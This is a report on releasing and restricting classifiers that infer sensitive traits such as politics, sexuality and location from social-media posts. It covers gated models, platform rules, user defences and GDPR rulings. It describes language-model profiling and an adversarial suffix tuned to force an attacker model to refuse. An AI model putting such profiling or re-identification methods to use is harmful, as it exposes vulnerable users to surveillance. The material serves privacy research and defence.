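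No known lawsuit has tested a use restriction on a user classifier or any other AI model, and McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that courts had not yet done so. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly violate AI developers' terms, and that developers have suspended some accounts but haven't sought damages or court orders. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful, partly because private terms can also discourage good-faith research and competition.

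A use-restricted licence probably works best against companies that have something to lose, but a harasser or a secret police force can ignore it. A firm that sells monitoring software to governments may have lawyers who check the licences of its components, and they might reject a component whose licence forbids surveillance. The licence also gives the author grounds to ask GitHub or Hugging Face to remove a copy that breaks its terms.

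### ISAAC's gated model and public scripts

One recent project combined several of these options. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) collected 527 million Reddit posts about race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight and skin tone for *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*. They published their code under the MIT licence. Anyone can use most of their models, such as those that classify whether a post is really about one of these subjects, under a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit.

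The researchers made an exception for the model that estimates where a user lives. It assigns users to a US state, or to a world region if they live outside the United States, based on the words they write, the forums they post in and the hours they are active. It identified the correct state for 75 percent of American test users, but for only 48 percent when the researchers removed place names from their posts. People who want this model must request it by email and accept an agreement that forbids re-identification, surveillance and profiling.

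Hemmatian and colleagues don't explain why this model in particular needs restricted access, though the terms suggest they worried about someone using it to track people. In an appendix, they even call the location models "publicly released" and say they lack the privacy risk of the training data. The training data remain private because they include posts in which people say where they live, and someone could trace those posts to Reddit accounts.

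The gate doesn't prevent anyone from building a similar model. The paper explains how to find people who have answered questions such as "where do you live", discard posts about moving or travel, and match the rest against a list of places. Public scripts then train the model, which the researchers kept simple so that a group with ordinary resources could retrain it. A stranger would still need a large collection of Reddit posts, and the archives the researchers used are no longer generally available. The basic idea was public long before ISAAC, which builds on a method Keith Harrigian published in 2018 for estimating a user's city.

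The ISAAC corpus itself includes an estimated home state for about 1.7 million of its roughly 30 million authors, so a stranger can learn where those people probably live without running the model. The researchers replaced usernames with random codes but kept Reddit's identifier for each post. Someone with an old Reddit archive could look up the identifier and recover the username. A person who had written about being gay could then end up on a list with their account name and probable home state.

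Hemmatian and colleagues acknowledge that someone could recover usernames this way and don't claim to have made it technically impossible. They kept the identifiers so that other researchers could reconstruct conversations and check the data, and they rely on a Data Use Agreement that forbids re-identification. To download the corpus from the project's website, a visitor registers with an email address, scrolls through the agreement and accepts it.

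The terms for using the code are also unclear. According to the paper's appendix, any use of the code repositories falls under the Data Use Agreement, which allows only non-commercial research. But the MIT licence on the same code permits any use, including commercial surveillance. A company accused of breaking the agreement could cite the licence in its defence.

### What a gate keeps out

Even a weak gate stops people who act on impulse and those who don't want to leave an email address. It also discourages companies and universities that take signed agreements seriously. The author knows who received the files and can stop giving them out. If someone breaks the agreement, the author can point to a named person who accepted the terms, which avoids one of the main problems with enforcing a public licence.

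If people must apply for access to the code, the protection this adds depends on how the author checks applicants. Hemmatian and colleagues describe no check of an applicant's identity or plans, so a misuser could presumably lie or use a throwaway email address. Authors could require a university address, a project description and proof of ethical approval. This would stop most impostors, but it would also exclude independent researchers and journalists. It might not stop a state university laboratory that works for the police, since the laboratory would meet these requirements.

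Once a request is approved, little prevents the recipient from sharing the files. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. A Reddit location model would attract far less attention, so a leak is less likely, but a single leak would let people get the files without requesting access.

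Authors could give each recipient a slightly different version of the weights, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its original recipient. McDuff and colleagues mention this technique, called fingerprinting, as a possible way to track violations. It might deter a researcher with a career to protect from leaking the weights, but it couldn't retrieve the leaked copy or show who was using it.

Requiring people to request access can also shut out legitimate users. Researchers have to email a Gmail address to get ISAAC's location model. If nobody is answering that address ten years from now, they won't be able to repeat studies that used the model.

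For some tools, a hosted service that returns only totals would be a better compromise. Hemmatian and colleagues recommend their location estimates for comparing states over time, which doesn't require knowing where any individual lives. They already host several of their other models on a web page that limits use. A similar page for the location model could accept a list of accounts and report how many probably live in each state. It would have to reject short lists. It would also have to reject lists that differ by only one account, because subtracting one result from the other would reveal that person's state.

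### When authors release the code anyway

Pathak and colleagues published the code that extracts expressions of identity from Twitter biographies and gave two reasons for doing so. First, they had repeatedly warned readers that the program shows how people present themselves, so using it to infer who they really are would lead to invalid conclusions. Second, because the program draws no new inferences, they didn't see how it would greatly help a malicious actor who already planned to use Twitter biographies.

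The warning offers little protection, because a harasser may not care whether a conclusion is valid. The second reason is convincing for this particular program, which splits a biography at commas, full stops and similar marks, removes filler such as "i love", and discards phrases that are too short or too long. A programmer could write something similar in an afternoon, and a simple search for "proud Muslim" would find many of the same people.

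The argument applies less well to the rest of the release. Pathak and colleagues also published the numbers behind their charts, which show the phrases most typical of groups such as Democrats or Republicans and are partly based on linked voter records. Someone could use these numbers to guess the party of a person who never stated it. The added risk is probably small, because many of the most partisan phrases are obvious to any American.

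They were more careful with the biographies than with the code. A contract prevented them from sharing the voter-linked data, and they offered researchers a separate random sample on request. They also promised to seriously consider requests from people with other life experiences to change these policies, but by then anyone could have copied the code.

Mehta and Goldwasser (2024), in *Using RL to Identify Divisive Perspectives Improves LLMs Abilities to Identify Communities*, released a tool that infers which social-media users share a perspective. A language model groups six users based on summaries of their posts and a hint, written by a much smaller model, about the issues that divide them, such as gun control. On political Reddit users, the hints raised the score from 42 to about 48, where 100 is a perfect grouping. Mehta and Goldwasser write that revealing which community a user belongs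 to could harm that person, but they published the full code and anonymized data and asked only that people use them with caution. The added risk is limited because a misuser could get most of the same result from the language model alone.

*SocioXplorer* is a finished tool for people who prefer a graphical interface to programming. It groups Twitter users by whom they retweet and YouTube users by whom they reply to (Chausson, Al Hariri et al., 2025). It lets an analyst name each group, see what its members discuss and, on Twitter, where they are, and open individual tweets on the platform. The developers tested it on up to 45 million tweets and released it under the Apache licence.

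Chausson and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they designed the tool's features to provide general insights, but can't guarantee that nobody will use it to identify individuals. They argue that research on misinformation and hate speech urgently needs such tools, and conclude that the benefits for research "outweigh any risk of misuse".

The developers' admission is candid, but their conclusion goes further than their evidence. They don't estimate how likely misuse is or how much harm it might do, or compare the full release with a hosted or gated version that might have kept most of the benefits. The features that show what a community talks about would work just as well for finding the most active members of a protest movement. The Apache licence allows anyone to use the code this way without permission, and the developers have no reliable way to find out.

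## Can platforms or users stop the inference by protecting the data?

A downloaded classifier needs posts to run on. Platforms can therefore try to prevent misuse by restricting access to posts, and users can try to prevent it by changing what they write or leave online.

### What the platforms forbid

X's *Restricted use cases* forbid developers who request data through its programming interface to "derive or infer, or store derived or inferred, information" about a user's health, politics, religion, ethnic origin, sexuality, union membership, money troubles or crimes. They also ban surveillance, background checks, "individual profiling" and the tracking of protests. Researchers may analyse posts in aggregate if they store no usernames or other identifiers. For example, a political scientist can report that 40 percent of a sample leans left, but can't keep a table showing which accounts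 do. The list of attributes omits age, gender and home region, though the ban on individual profiling might cover a program such as M3.

Under X's *Developer Agreement*, X may audit a developer once a year. Developers must delete a post within 24 hours if X or the user asks, and those who lose access must delete all X data within ten business days. Scraping, or copying pages automatically without the official interface, leads to a permanent ban.

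X can count the posts a developer requests, but it can't see what the developer's program infers from them. Outsiders have therefore exposed some of the best-known abuses. Geofeedia promoted its software to police for monitoring protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut the company off in 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union obtained records of its dealings with police. The babysitter-screening service Predictim lost access only after a newspaper wrote about it. X bans surveillance, but it is still on the list of platforms that ICE's contractors may track.

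Reddit introduced a Public Content Policy in 2024. According to ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*, the policy greatly limits what outside parties may do with users' posts.

The rules for outsiders don't bind the platforms themselves. X infers users' age range and interests, including politics, under its May 2026 privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. X may also draw inferences from sensitive information where the law permits. Reddit's July 2026 policy, also on ConductAtlas, mentions inferring age range and gender.

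Bluesky's seven rules for developers cover matters such as spam, moderation and security, but none mentions inferring users' attributes. A developer who ignores known violations of Bluesky's terms may lose access to the services that Bluesky runs, but this is a weak threat because the developer can still collect posts elsewhere on the network. Bluesky uses the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets other companies run their own apps and servers on the same network. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* apply only to its own app, and its privacy notice warns that profiles and posts made through other apps are public and outside its control.

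### What closing access achieves

Restricting API access works best against people who need fresh data on many accounts. Such restrictions ended Botometer's live service within weeks. They also make existing classifiers less useful over time, because old posts reveal little about new users or recent events.

Even if a platform blocks programs that open thousands of profiles an hour, a stalker needs only one profile, and some language models can open it themselves. Old posts also remain available to anyone who saved a copy. Emmery and colleagues took their Reddit posts from two years of snapshots by Pushshift, an independent archive, and anyone who saved those snapshots still has the posts. Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, may be another source. X requires anyone who receives its posts from a developer to accept its terms, but it can't enforce them by revoking developer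 access if the buyer has no developer account.

Much of the burden of data restrictions falls on independent researchers. In August 2024, the US congresswoman Zoe Lofgren (2024) addressed researchers' access to Reddit, which had restricted its interface the year before. Reddit had promised a programme for researchers, but *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (Snurb, 2025), a set of notes from a conference talk, reports that it had not appeared. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an entry in a Brazilian research group's index of platform access, is more favourable, reporting that Reddit offers free access for non-commercial research in the European Union and Britain, with conditions and limits on the number of requests. Both accounts can be true if researchers can get some data but not enough for large studies.

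Closing access can also undermine a practice that protects users. X recommends that researchers share only post IDs, so that another team that wants to repeat a study must request the posts again. Any posts that users have deleted by then drop out of the dataset. But if the second team can't get access, the IDs are useless to it, and the first team has a reason to share full copies instead.

### Deleting the posts that matter

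Users can delete posts without waiting for a platform to act. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, by Reagle (2023), is based on interviews with Reddit users. Most interviewees weren't very worried that copies of their deleted posts survived elsewhere, as long as nobody could easily connect the copies to their identity or other activity.

Knowing which posts to delete is harder, because the revealing ones may look harmless. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds them. A language model reads each post separately and extracts the people, places, habits and circumstances mentioned, and how they are related. The program joins these into a graph, a network in which each item links to the post it came from. To infer someone's income, for example, it retrieves the parts of the graph about work and money, then asks the model for a guess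 and the entries that support it. The links lead from those entries back to the posts.

In one synthetic profile, no post stated the user's income. GraphProfiler predicted a low income from mentions of budgeting, part-time work and student life. When the researchers removed the posts it had cited, the prediction changed to "medium". When they instead removed the same number of random posts, it stayed "low".

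Khan and colleagues tested GraphProfiler on SynthPAI, a collection of invented user histories, with GPT-4o as the language model. GraphProfiler inferred eight attributes with an overall success rate of 86.7 percent, slightly below the 88.7 and 88.3 percent of two profilers that don't use a graph. The scoring was generous, since naming the right country could count as a success even if the correct answer was a city, and an age range counted if it included the person's age.

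GraphProfiler was also tested on 93,591 comments by 208 real Reddit users, after comments that directly stated the author's age or sex were removed. It succeeded for 80.8 percent of users on age and 88.5 percent on sex, or 84.6 percent overall. Giving GPT-4o a user's whole history at once worked better, at 92.1 percent, but failed for seven users whose histories were too long for the model. For each inference, GraphProfiler typically cited only about 3 percent of the user's comments.

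For the deletion test, Khan and colleagues chose 30 users from each dataset whose attributes GraphProfiler had inferred correctly. They deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the graph from the rest and repeated the inference.

| Dataset | Before deletion | After deleting cited posts | After deleting as many random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Reddit users | 100% | 73.3% | 88.3% |
| Synthetic users | 100% | 66.4% | 80.9% |

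The starting point is 100 percent only because the researchers selected successful inferences. Some of these might have failed on a second attempt even with nothing deleted. The gap between the last two columns, about 15 percentage points in each dataset, is therefore a better measure of what a user gains by knowing which posts to delete. Deleting the cited posts lowered an automatic score of similarity to the original history by 2.8 points out of 100 for real users and 9.3 for synthetic users, whose histories were shorter. The score doesn't measure whether the deleted posts mattered to the person who wrote them.

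GraphProfiler cites the posts behind an inference, which could save a user from rewriting or deleting an entire history, but the citations can also help an attacker. A police officer who suspects someone with 200 posts could read the six or so that the program cites and quickly judge whether the inference is right. When Khan and colleagues gave a language model only the cited comments of real users, it inferred the attribute correctly 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for random comments. An attacker can also keep the graph, add new posts as they appear and query it about other attributes.

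The attacker has an advantage because long histories often contain several clues to the same attribute. After each round of deletion, the user has to run GraphProfiler again to find the clues that remain. Even if it then guesses wrong, a better profiler may still infer the attribute.

### Splitting accounts

A user can write revealing posts under a second account instead of deleting them, so that a classifier that reads only the main account lacks those clues. The user has to keep everything that hints at the sensitive attribute on the second account, because dividing posts at random would leave similar clues on both.

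The second account may then be very easy to classify. For example, if it posts only in a forum for gay Muslims, people can infer the user's religion and sexual orientation without a classifier. Splitting activity between accounts therefore protects people mainly against identification, and only until someone links the two accounts.

There seems to be no good measurement of how much splitting posts between two accounts lowers the accuracy of attribute inference, but Lermen and colleagues' low success rate in matching Reddit users across film forums shows that linking accounts can be difficult. Splitting keeps the posts' meaning intact, but mentioning the same job, town or unusual hobby on both accounts makes them easier to link.

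### Adding misleading posts

A user can also leave the revealing posts online and add decoys that point to other conclusions. *Multifaceted Privacy* (Zakhary, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) presents Aegis, a program that suggests topics for these decoys. It is meant to hide one attribute without obscuring others, so that a Black Lives Matter activist, for example, could conceal her location while keeping her politics visible.

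Aegis assumes that the attacker finds out who writes about each of the user's topics and averages the results. If *n* is the number of topics and *sᵢ(v)* is the share of posts on topic *i* by people with attribute value *v*, the attacker's estimate for that value is

estimate(v) = [s₁(v) + s₂(v) + … + sₙ(v)] / n

In one example, a man with a new account posts #gowarriors to support a basketball team. The estimate for "male" is 43 percentage points higher than for "female". Posting #womenintech reduces the gap to 19 points, #organicfood to 11 and #bodybuilding to 7. Aegis treats his gender as hidden once the gap is below 10 points.

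Zakhary and colleagues also tested how many decoys it takes to hide a user's home state among three states. On average, a topic weakly associated with a state required one decoy, and a strongly associated topic required four. Someone who mostly writes about local events might therefore have to fill four-fifths of a timeline with decoys. Aegis only suggests the topics, so the user has to write each decoy in a natural style.

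These results don't show how often an attacker would be wrong. With a gap of 7 points, an attacker who picks the more likely gender may still be right. Zakhary and colleagues also tested Aegis only against the attack it was designed for. An attacker who gave less weight to topics the user mentioned only once might see through the decoys.

The original posts keep their meaning, but the user's followers have to read the decoys too. Aegis also relies on the kind of classifier it defends against, because it needs data on what kinds of people write about each topic. Zakhary and colleagues got this data by using software to infer the gender and ethnicity of people who had posted on Twitter.

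### Disguising style

Stylometry is the analysis of writing style, such as a preference for certain words or punctuation. A program can disguise style by changing characters, replacing words, paraphrasing, or translating a text into another language and back. Emmery and colleagues explained how to judge such a program when they presented their Reddit corpus in 2024, but they didn't test one.

They argue that the disguise should reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance and no further. If a classifier that chooses between two equally common labels is right only 10 percent of the time, the disguise has made conservatives sound like liberals and vice versa. Many users wouldn't want that, and an attacker who noticed could reverse the labels and be right 90 percent of the time. The text should also remain grammatical and keep its meaning. Because users rarely know which classifier they face,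 the disguise should work against classifiers its developer has never seen.

Experiments from 2012 by Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt suggest that people can disguise their writing style fairly easily. When participants with no training in stylometry tried to hide their style in a new passage, programs that identify authors did no better than random guessing. Machine translation did not disguise style effectively. Because the participants wrote new passages, the experiment doesn't show how much meaning an existing post would lose if it were rewritten to hide its author's style. It also tested only whether programs could identify authors, not whether they could infer attributes. Disguising style does little against a language model that relies on content. For example, someone who mentions Melbourne's hook turns gives away the city in any style.

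### Rewriting posts with a language model

A language model can also remove clues from the content. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which does this before a user posts. One model identifies the words it relies on most when inferring an attribute. A second model simulates an attack by guessing the attribute and explaining the guess step by step, then uses those words and the explanation to rewrite the text. The process then repeats.

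On SynthPAI, rewriting comments using TRACE with GPT-4o lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as an attacker from 70.64 to 33.93 percent, while an older rewriting method lowered it to 41.90 percent. On another set of synthetic comments, the older method did slightly better, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy to 25.71 percent, compared with 26.67 percent for TRACE.

In a separate comparison, a language model scored the rewritten comments for readability, preserved meaning and lack of invented content. TRACE scored about 81 out of 100 in one test and 87 in another, compared with about 92 and 88 for the older method. TRACE's stronger protection thus came with some loss of quality.

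The benefit also varied by attribute. These are some of the results for Llama 2 13B, an older downloadable model, as the attacker:

| Attribute | Accuracy before rewriting | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 73.6% | 6.9% |
| Place of birth | 83.8% | 15.0% |
| Occupation | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| Gender | 79.3% | 52.8% |
| Income | 51.3% | 41.3% |

Yan and colleagues cite gender and income as attributes that rewriting can't fully protect. This is convincing for income, but if men and women are about equally common in the data, the 52.8 percent for gender is close to chance, which is the best possible result by Emmery and colleagues' standard.

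Yan and colleagues reduce accuracy further by adding a suffix to the text. A program tries thousands of random changes to the suffix and keeps those that make the attacker's model more likely to begin its answer with "I cannot" or a similar refusal. Combined with rewriting, the suffix lowered accuracy to below 5 percent on the downloadable models they tested. When they used the suffix alone, semantic similarity to the original stayed at about 98 percent because the original wording was left intact.

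The suffix is much less useful than it appears from these figures. The program needs a model's next-word probabilities to create it, so Yan and colleagues couldn't test this defence on GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker who notices a strange string at the end of every post can also delete it. And a conventional classifier that counts words or followed accounts can't refuse a request, so the suffix gives no protection against most of the released tools described in this report.

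### Attackers can adapt

Yan and colleagues' attackers used fixed models, but because the code for TRACE is public, a real attacker could use it to rewrite thousands of labelled posts and train a new classifier on the results. Retraining won't help if the rewriting has removed every clue to someone's city, but if people from different cities still tend to discuss different subjects, the new classifier can learn to use those differences. Using a defence may also be revealing, because if members of a persecuted religion rewrite their posts more often than other people do, signs of rewriting become a clue to religion.

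Users also can't apply these defences to copies that other people already have. Rewriting old posts leaves the originals in every archive that saved them, and comparing the two versions would show what the user wanted to hide. On an open network, even the platform may be unable to remove everything. Bluesky's 2024 terms, as reproduced by ToS;DR, a website that reviews terms of service, did not guarantee that a deletion would reach the whole network.

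### What friends give away

The messages a user receives may reveal sensitive attributes even if the user's own posts don't. In *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text* (2017), Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky trained classifiers on public tweets that other people had addressed to a user. Some of these tweets reveal the user's gender directly, with words like "bro" or "ladies", and others reveal it through their subject or tone.

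The classifier got gender right for 79.8 percent of users from the messages they received, compared with 75.2 percent from their own tweets. For religion, the figures were 74.4 and 71.5 percent, though always guessing "Christian" would have been right for about 63 percent. But for age, users' own tweets gave better estimates than the messages they received. Messages from about 20 people provided most of the benefit, so an attacker doesn't need messages from all of a user's contacts.

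Jurgens and colleagues also simulated a defence in which users gain new contacts whose messages point to a different attribute. If users knew exactly which features the classifier used, increasing their contacts by 25 percent reduced its accuracy on gender, religion and extroversion to about chance. Without that knowledge, a woman who added contacts who write to men would need about 80 percent more contacts to hide her gender. The simulation assumed that these people would write to her exactly as they had written to the men, which is unlikely. Making an account private or restricting replies is more practical but limits the user's public conversations.

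### Why differential privacy doesn't stop inference

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a released statistic or model reveals little about whether any one person's record was in the data. It works by adding random noise to the computation. Let *S* and *S′* be two datasets that differ by one person's record, *M* the noisy program and *E* any set of possible outputs. The program is differentially private if, for all such datasets and outputs,

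Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less one record can change what the program is likely to release. This protects people in the training data, but it doesn't prevent anyone from applying the resulting model to them.

Suppose the police train their classifier on 100,000 posts by 1,000 supporters of the banned movement, and 3,000 of those posts are in a forum on press freedom. That is 3 percent, compared with 1 percent for other people, so, as in the earlier example, each post there triples the odds that its author is a supporter. One supporter wrote 100 of the posts, including ten in the forum. Without her, the share would be 2,990/99,900, or 2.993 percent. Differential privacy hides this difference, so nobody can tell from the classifier whether her posts helped to train it. But each forum post still roughly triples the odds, so if the police run the classifier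 on her account, all ten of her forum posts will make it more likely to label her a supporter.

Adding enough noise to hide the difference between 3 percent and 1 percent would protect her but make the classifier useless for research. Differential privacy is designed to preserve such general patterns because researchers want to learn them.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, show how the guarantee limits a different kind of attribute inference. They measure how much a data release raises an attacker's chance of guessing a person's missing attribute, assuming the attacker already knows everyone else's records. For state-level data from the 2020 US census, they calculate that the release could raise the chance of correctly inferring a disease that affects one person in 10,000 by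 less than 0.001 percentage points. This limits what an attacker can learn from a person's inclusion in the data. In the police example, however, the attacker learns from the pattern in other supporters' posts and from the woman's own public posts, neither of which depends on whether her record was used in training.

The guarantee is still valuable for people whose posts researchers use to train a classifier for a sensitive attribute. For example, if the training data contain posts only from people who have said they are gay, showing that someone's posts were included would reveal that person's sexuality.

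Differential privacy can also add noise to text before its release. This could hide clues in a user's own posts, but Jurgens and colleagues point out that it would also have to alter the messages other people send to that user.

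## Which laws cover inferred attributes, and whom can they reach?

Users can't stop a stranger from running a classifier on their public posts, but the law can forbid it. The strictest general rules are in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers the European Union and some neighbours, including Norway, where a national act puts it into force, according to Linklaters' *Data Protected Norway*. The GDPR has no separate category for inferences, so its protection depends on whether a label relates to an identifiable person and whether the regulation treats the attribute as especially sensitive.

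### When a guess counts as protected data

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A label on an account under a real name clearly qualifies. A label on a pseudonymous account qualifies if someone could identify the owner by means that people are reasonably likely to use, considering the cost and time. Whether a label qualifies can therefore change with technology. Lermen and colleagues found that an agent can name some pseudonymous users for a few dollars each, so more account owners now count as identifiable.

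Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. Article 9 also prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless a listed exception applies. These include data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Age, gender and home region aren't special categories, so someone who runs M3 on European users needs a legal basis but doesn't need an Article 9 exception.

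The EU's Court of Justice held in August 2022 (Case C-184/20) that data can reveal a sensitive attribute indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded environmental organisation to declare his private interests, and officials would have put much of the declaration online, including his partner's name. The Court ruled that publishing the name counted as processing special-category data, because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it.

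Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, concerned Meta's practice of linking people's visits to other websites with their Facebook accounts. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data reveal a sensitive attribute, even if the information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it. If a private company had compiled the list of protest supporters in the earlier police example, Article 9 would protect the 9,800 people listed by mistake as well as the 1,800 supporters. In a 2024 case about online orders for pharmacy medicines, the Court added that Article 9 also covers inferences that are only probable, so an order counts as health data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else.

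The rulings don't specify how weak a clue can be and still count as special-category data. In Kosinski and colleagues' model, liking Britney Spears counted as a sign that a man was gay. If every such clue were special-category data, Article 9 would cover nearly everything on a social network, and few companies could comply. This question doesn't arise for a classifier that infers users' politics or religion, because its output explicitly labels a protected attribute.

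### Public posts, research and private use

One exception in Article 9 covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". A woman who writes "proud Muslim" in a public biography has probably made her religion public in this sense. If a man only mentions that he is tired from fasting, he has published that remark, but hardly the conclusion that he is Muslim. In the Meta case, the Court required a clear, deliberate choice to make the data available to everyone. Visiting a website doesn't meet that standard, and clicking a "Like" button does so only if the user has knowingly chosen a public setting.

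The exception for data that people have made public is a poor fit for attribute inference, even when a classifier uses only public posts, because it produces something the person hasn't stated. Even when someone has stated an attribute openly, companies don't have unlimited permission to use data about it. The privacy activist Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and in October 2024 the Court ruled that this didn't allow Meta to use other data about his sexuality for personalised advertising.

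Research has an exception too, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as replacing names with codes. German law, for example, lets researchers process special-category data without consent if the research requires it and their interest substantially outweighs that of the people concerned. A university could rely on this exception to study polarization, but an employer who downloaded the university's labels to screen applicants could not, because the exception depends on the purpose of each use.

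The GDPR also exempts "purely personal or household" activity. Someone who runs a classifier on a friend out of curiosity may fall under this exemption, but loses it by posting the result publicly. The Court set that limit in 2003, under an earlier law, in the case of a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues, including one woman's foot injury, on a web page.

A separate EU directive covers police forces. It lets them process special-category data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, and generally only if a law authorises the processing or the person has manifestly made the data public. National security falls outside both the GDPR and the directive, so European data protection is weakest against the agencies that can do the most with a list of dissenters.

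### Publishing code and running it

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A project can have several controllers at different stages.

| Activity | Personal data | Likely controller |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts to train a classifier | Posts and training labels | The researchers' university |
| Publishing source code | None, if the files contain no user data | Nobody |
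| Publishing model weights | Depends on what the weights contain | The publisher, if they reveal something about individuals |
| Publishing labelled accounts | The labels | The publisher |
| Hosting a classifier for visitors | Submitted accounts and results | The host, the visitor or both |
| Running a downloaded classifier | Posts and new labels | Whoever runs it |

A programmer who publishes only code doesn't choose whom other people classify with it, so whoever uses the code is the controller for that use. The GDPR encourages software makers to design for privacy but doesn't make them responsible for what every customer does. A research team still has to justify how it collected its own training data, even if it never releases the data.

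Weights are a harder case. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model that stores a number for each common word probably reveals little about anyone. But a classifier that uses contacts may store a number for each followed account, measuring how strongly following that account suggests support for a protest movement. Its weights then contain information about the movement's organisers, and publishing them could expose the organisers' politics.

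Two newer EU laws restrict advertising based on sensitive inferences. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with special-category data. Since October 2025, another regulation has applied a similar ban to online political advertising. A campaign that inferred voters' religion from their posts couldn't lawfully use those labels to choose who sees an online advertisement, even if it had another legal basis for creating the labels.

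### Grindr and the company that received its data

Norwegian regulators have applied Article 9 to what anyone can infer, without software, from a person's use of Grindr, a dating app mainly for gay, bisexual and transgender people. The law firm CMS reports that in December 2021 Norway fined Grindr's operator 65 million kroner for passing users' data to advertising partners without a valid legal basis.

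A Norwegian appeal board ruled that the fact that someone uses Grindr is special-category data, because users very likely belong to a sexual minority, even if nobody knows which one (Rubash, 2023, *Norway DPA’s privacy fine against Grindr affirmed on appeal*). The board rejected Grindr's argument that using the app didn't reveal anyone's sexual orientation. Grindr then took the Norwegian state to court and lost, according to Digi.no's *Personvernforordningen*.

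In October 2026, the same regulator fined Xandr, an American advertising company now owned by Microsoft, for unlawfully processing data it had received from Grindr. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) lists Article 9 among the legal grounds. The fine was 92 million kroner, or about €8.5 million, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint* (Kaldestad, 2026). The council had brought the complaint with the privacy group noyb.

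A company that buys sensitive labels can therefore be punished along with the one that supplied them. But the decision came six years after the 2020 complaint. *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Xandr deleted records during the investigation. The regulator also based the maximum fine on Xandr's own turnover, which limited it to €20 million. The GDPR's other limit, 4% of turnover, would have been billions if applied to Microsoft, Xandr's parent company. *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* (Chen, 2026) notes that Xandr had three weeks to appeal.

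### Shinigami Eyes: a public tool with an unknown operator

Regulators have a much harder task when they don't know who runs a tool, as with Shinigami Eyes. This browser extension colours accounts green if it lists them as friendly to transgender people and red if it lists them as hostile. It works on Twitter, Bluesky, Reddit, Facebook and other sites, and its source code is public under the MIT licence.

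According to the Shinigami Eyes website, the first list came from "a mix of manual labeling and machine learning". Users can add to it by right-clicking a name and choosing a label. The extension then sends the operator the account's address, the label and, where relevant, part of the post, according to its *Privacy policy*. If automatic or human checks find the label trustworthy, a later version may show the new colour to everyone.

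Under the labelling rules, users shouldn't mark someone as hostile for being conservative, using outdated terms or worrying about free speech, or as friendly just because they are transgender. A green name is therefore meant to record someone's support for transgender people, not their gender identity. But a person's stance on transgender rights may be a political opinion or philosophical belief, which Article 9 protects.

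The extension is meant to help transgender people see whom they can trust before they start talking. Its anonymous author, who is transgender, explains on the website that the attitude of an openly conservative group is easy to guess, but that guessing is much harder in moderately progressive communities, such as feminist or atheist ones. One user asked on the Chrome Web Store for a version that works on LinkedIn, to avoid working for or with hostile people. The wish is understandable, but that version would make the extension a tool for choosing colleagues.

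### A list without names

Shinigami Eyes stores its labels in a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether something is on a list without storing the list. The filter is a row of *m* bits, all 0 at first. To add a name, the program runs it through *k* hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a name, it calculates the same positions and reports a match if all the bits there are 1. If any bit is 0, the name was never added.

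Sometimes other names happen to have set all those bits, and the program reports a match for a name that nobody added. After *n* names, the chance of this is approximately

p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With ten bits per name (m/n = 10) and seven hash functions, about half the bits are 1. The chance that seven given bits are all 1 is about 0.503⁷, or 0.8 percent. The Shinigami Eyes website mentions such errors but says there should be very few. An affected name gets the same wrong colour every time, in every copy that uses the same filter, even if that person has never written about the subject.

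The filter also doesn't keep the list secret. Suppose the list contains 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts. Anyone with all the usernames could check each one and get 1,000 true matches and about 811 false ones, so 55 percent of the matches would be right. They could then read the matching accounts to make the list more accurate. Leaving names out of the file doesn't make the data anonymous, because anyone with the filter can still check a named person against it.

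### The complaint and the ban

*Electronic Frontier Norway (EFN) reports “Shinigami Eyes” to the Norwegian DPA* (EDRi, March 2021) described a complaint by the digital-rights group EFN. EFN had read the public source code and found that users' labels went to an Amazon server in the United States. It couldn't discover who operated the service, how the editorial checks worked, or how people could see their own data or ask to be left out. It argued that the tool violated Article 9.

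EFN also warned that the extension could mark transgender people as "trans-friendly" without their consent and help harassers find them. The labelling rules reduce this risk but don't remove it. Many people who openly support transgender rights aren't transgender, but a harasser would probably find transgender people much faster by starting from the green names than by searching at random. Because EFN could read the code, it could see where the labels went without the operator's cooperation.

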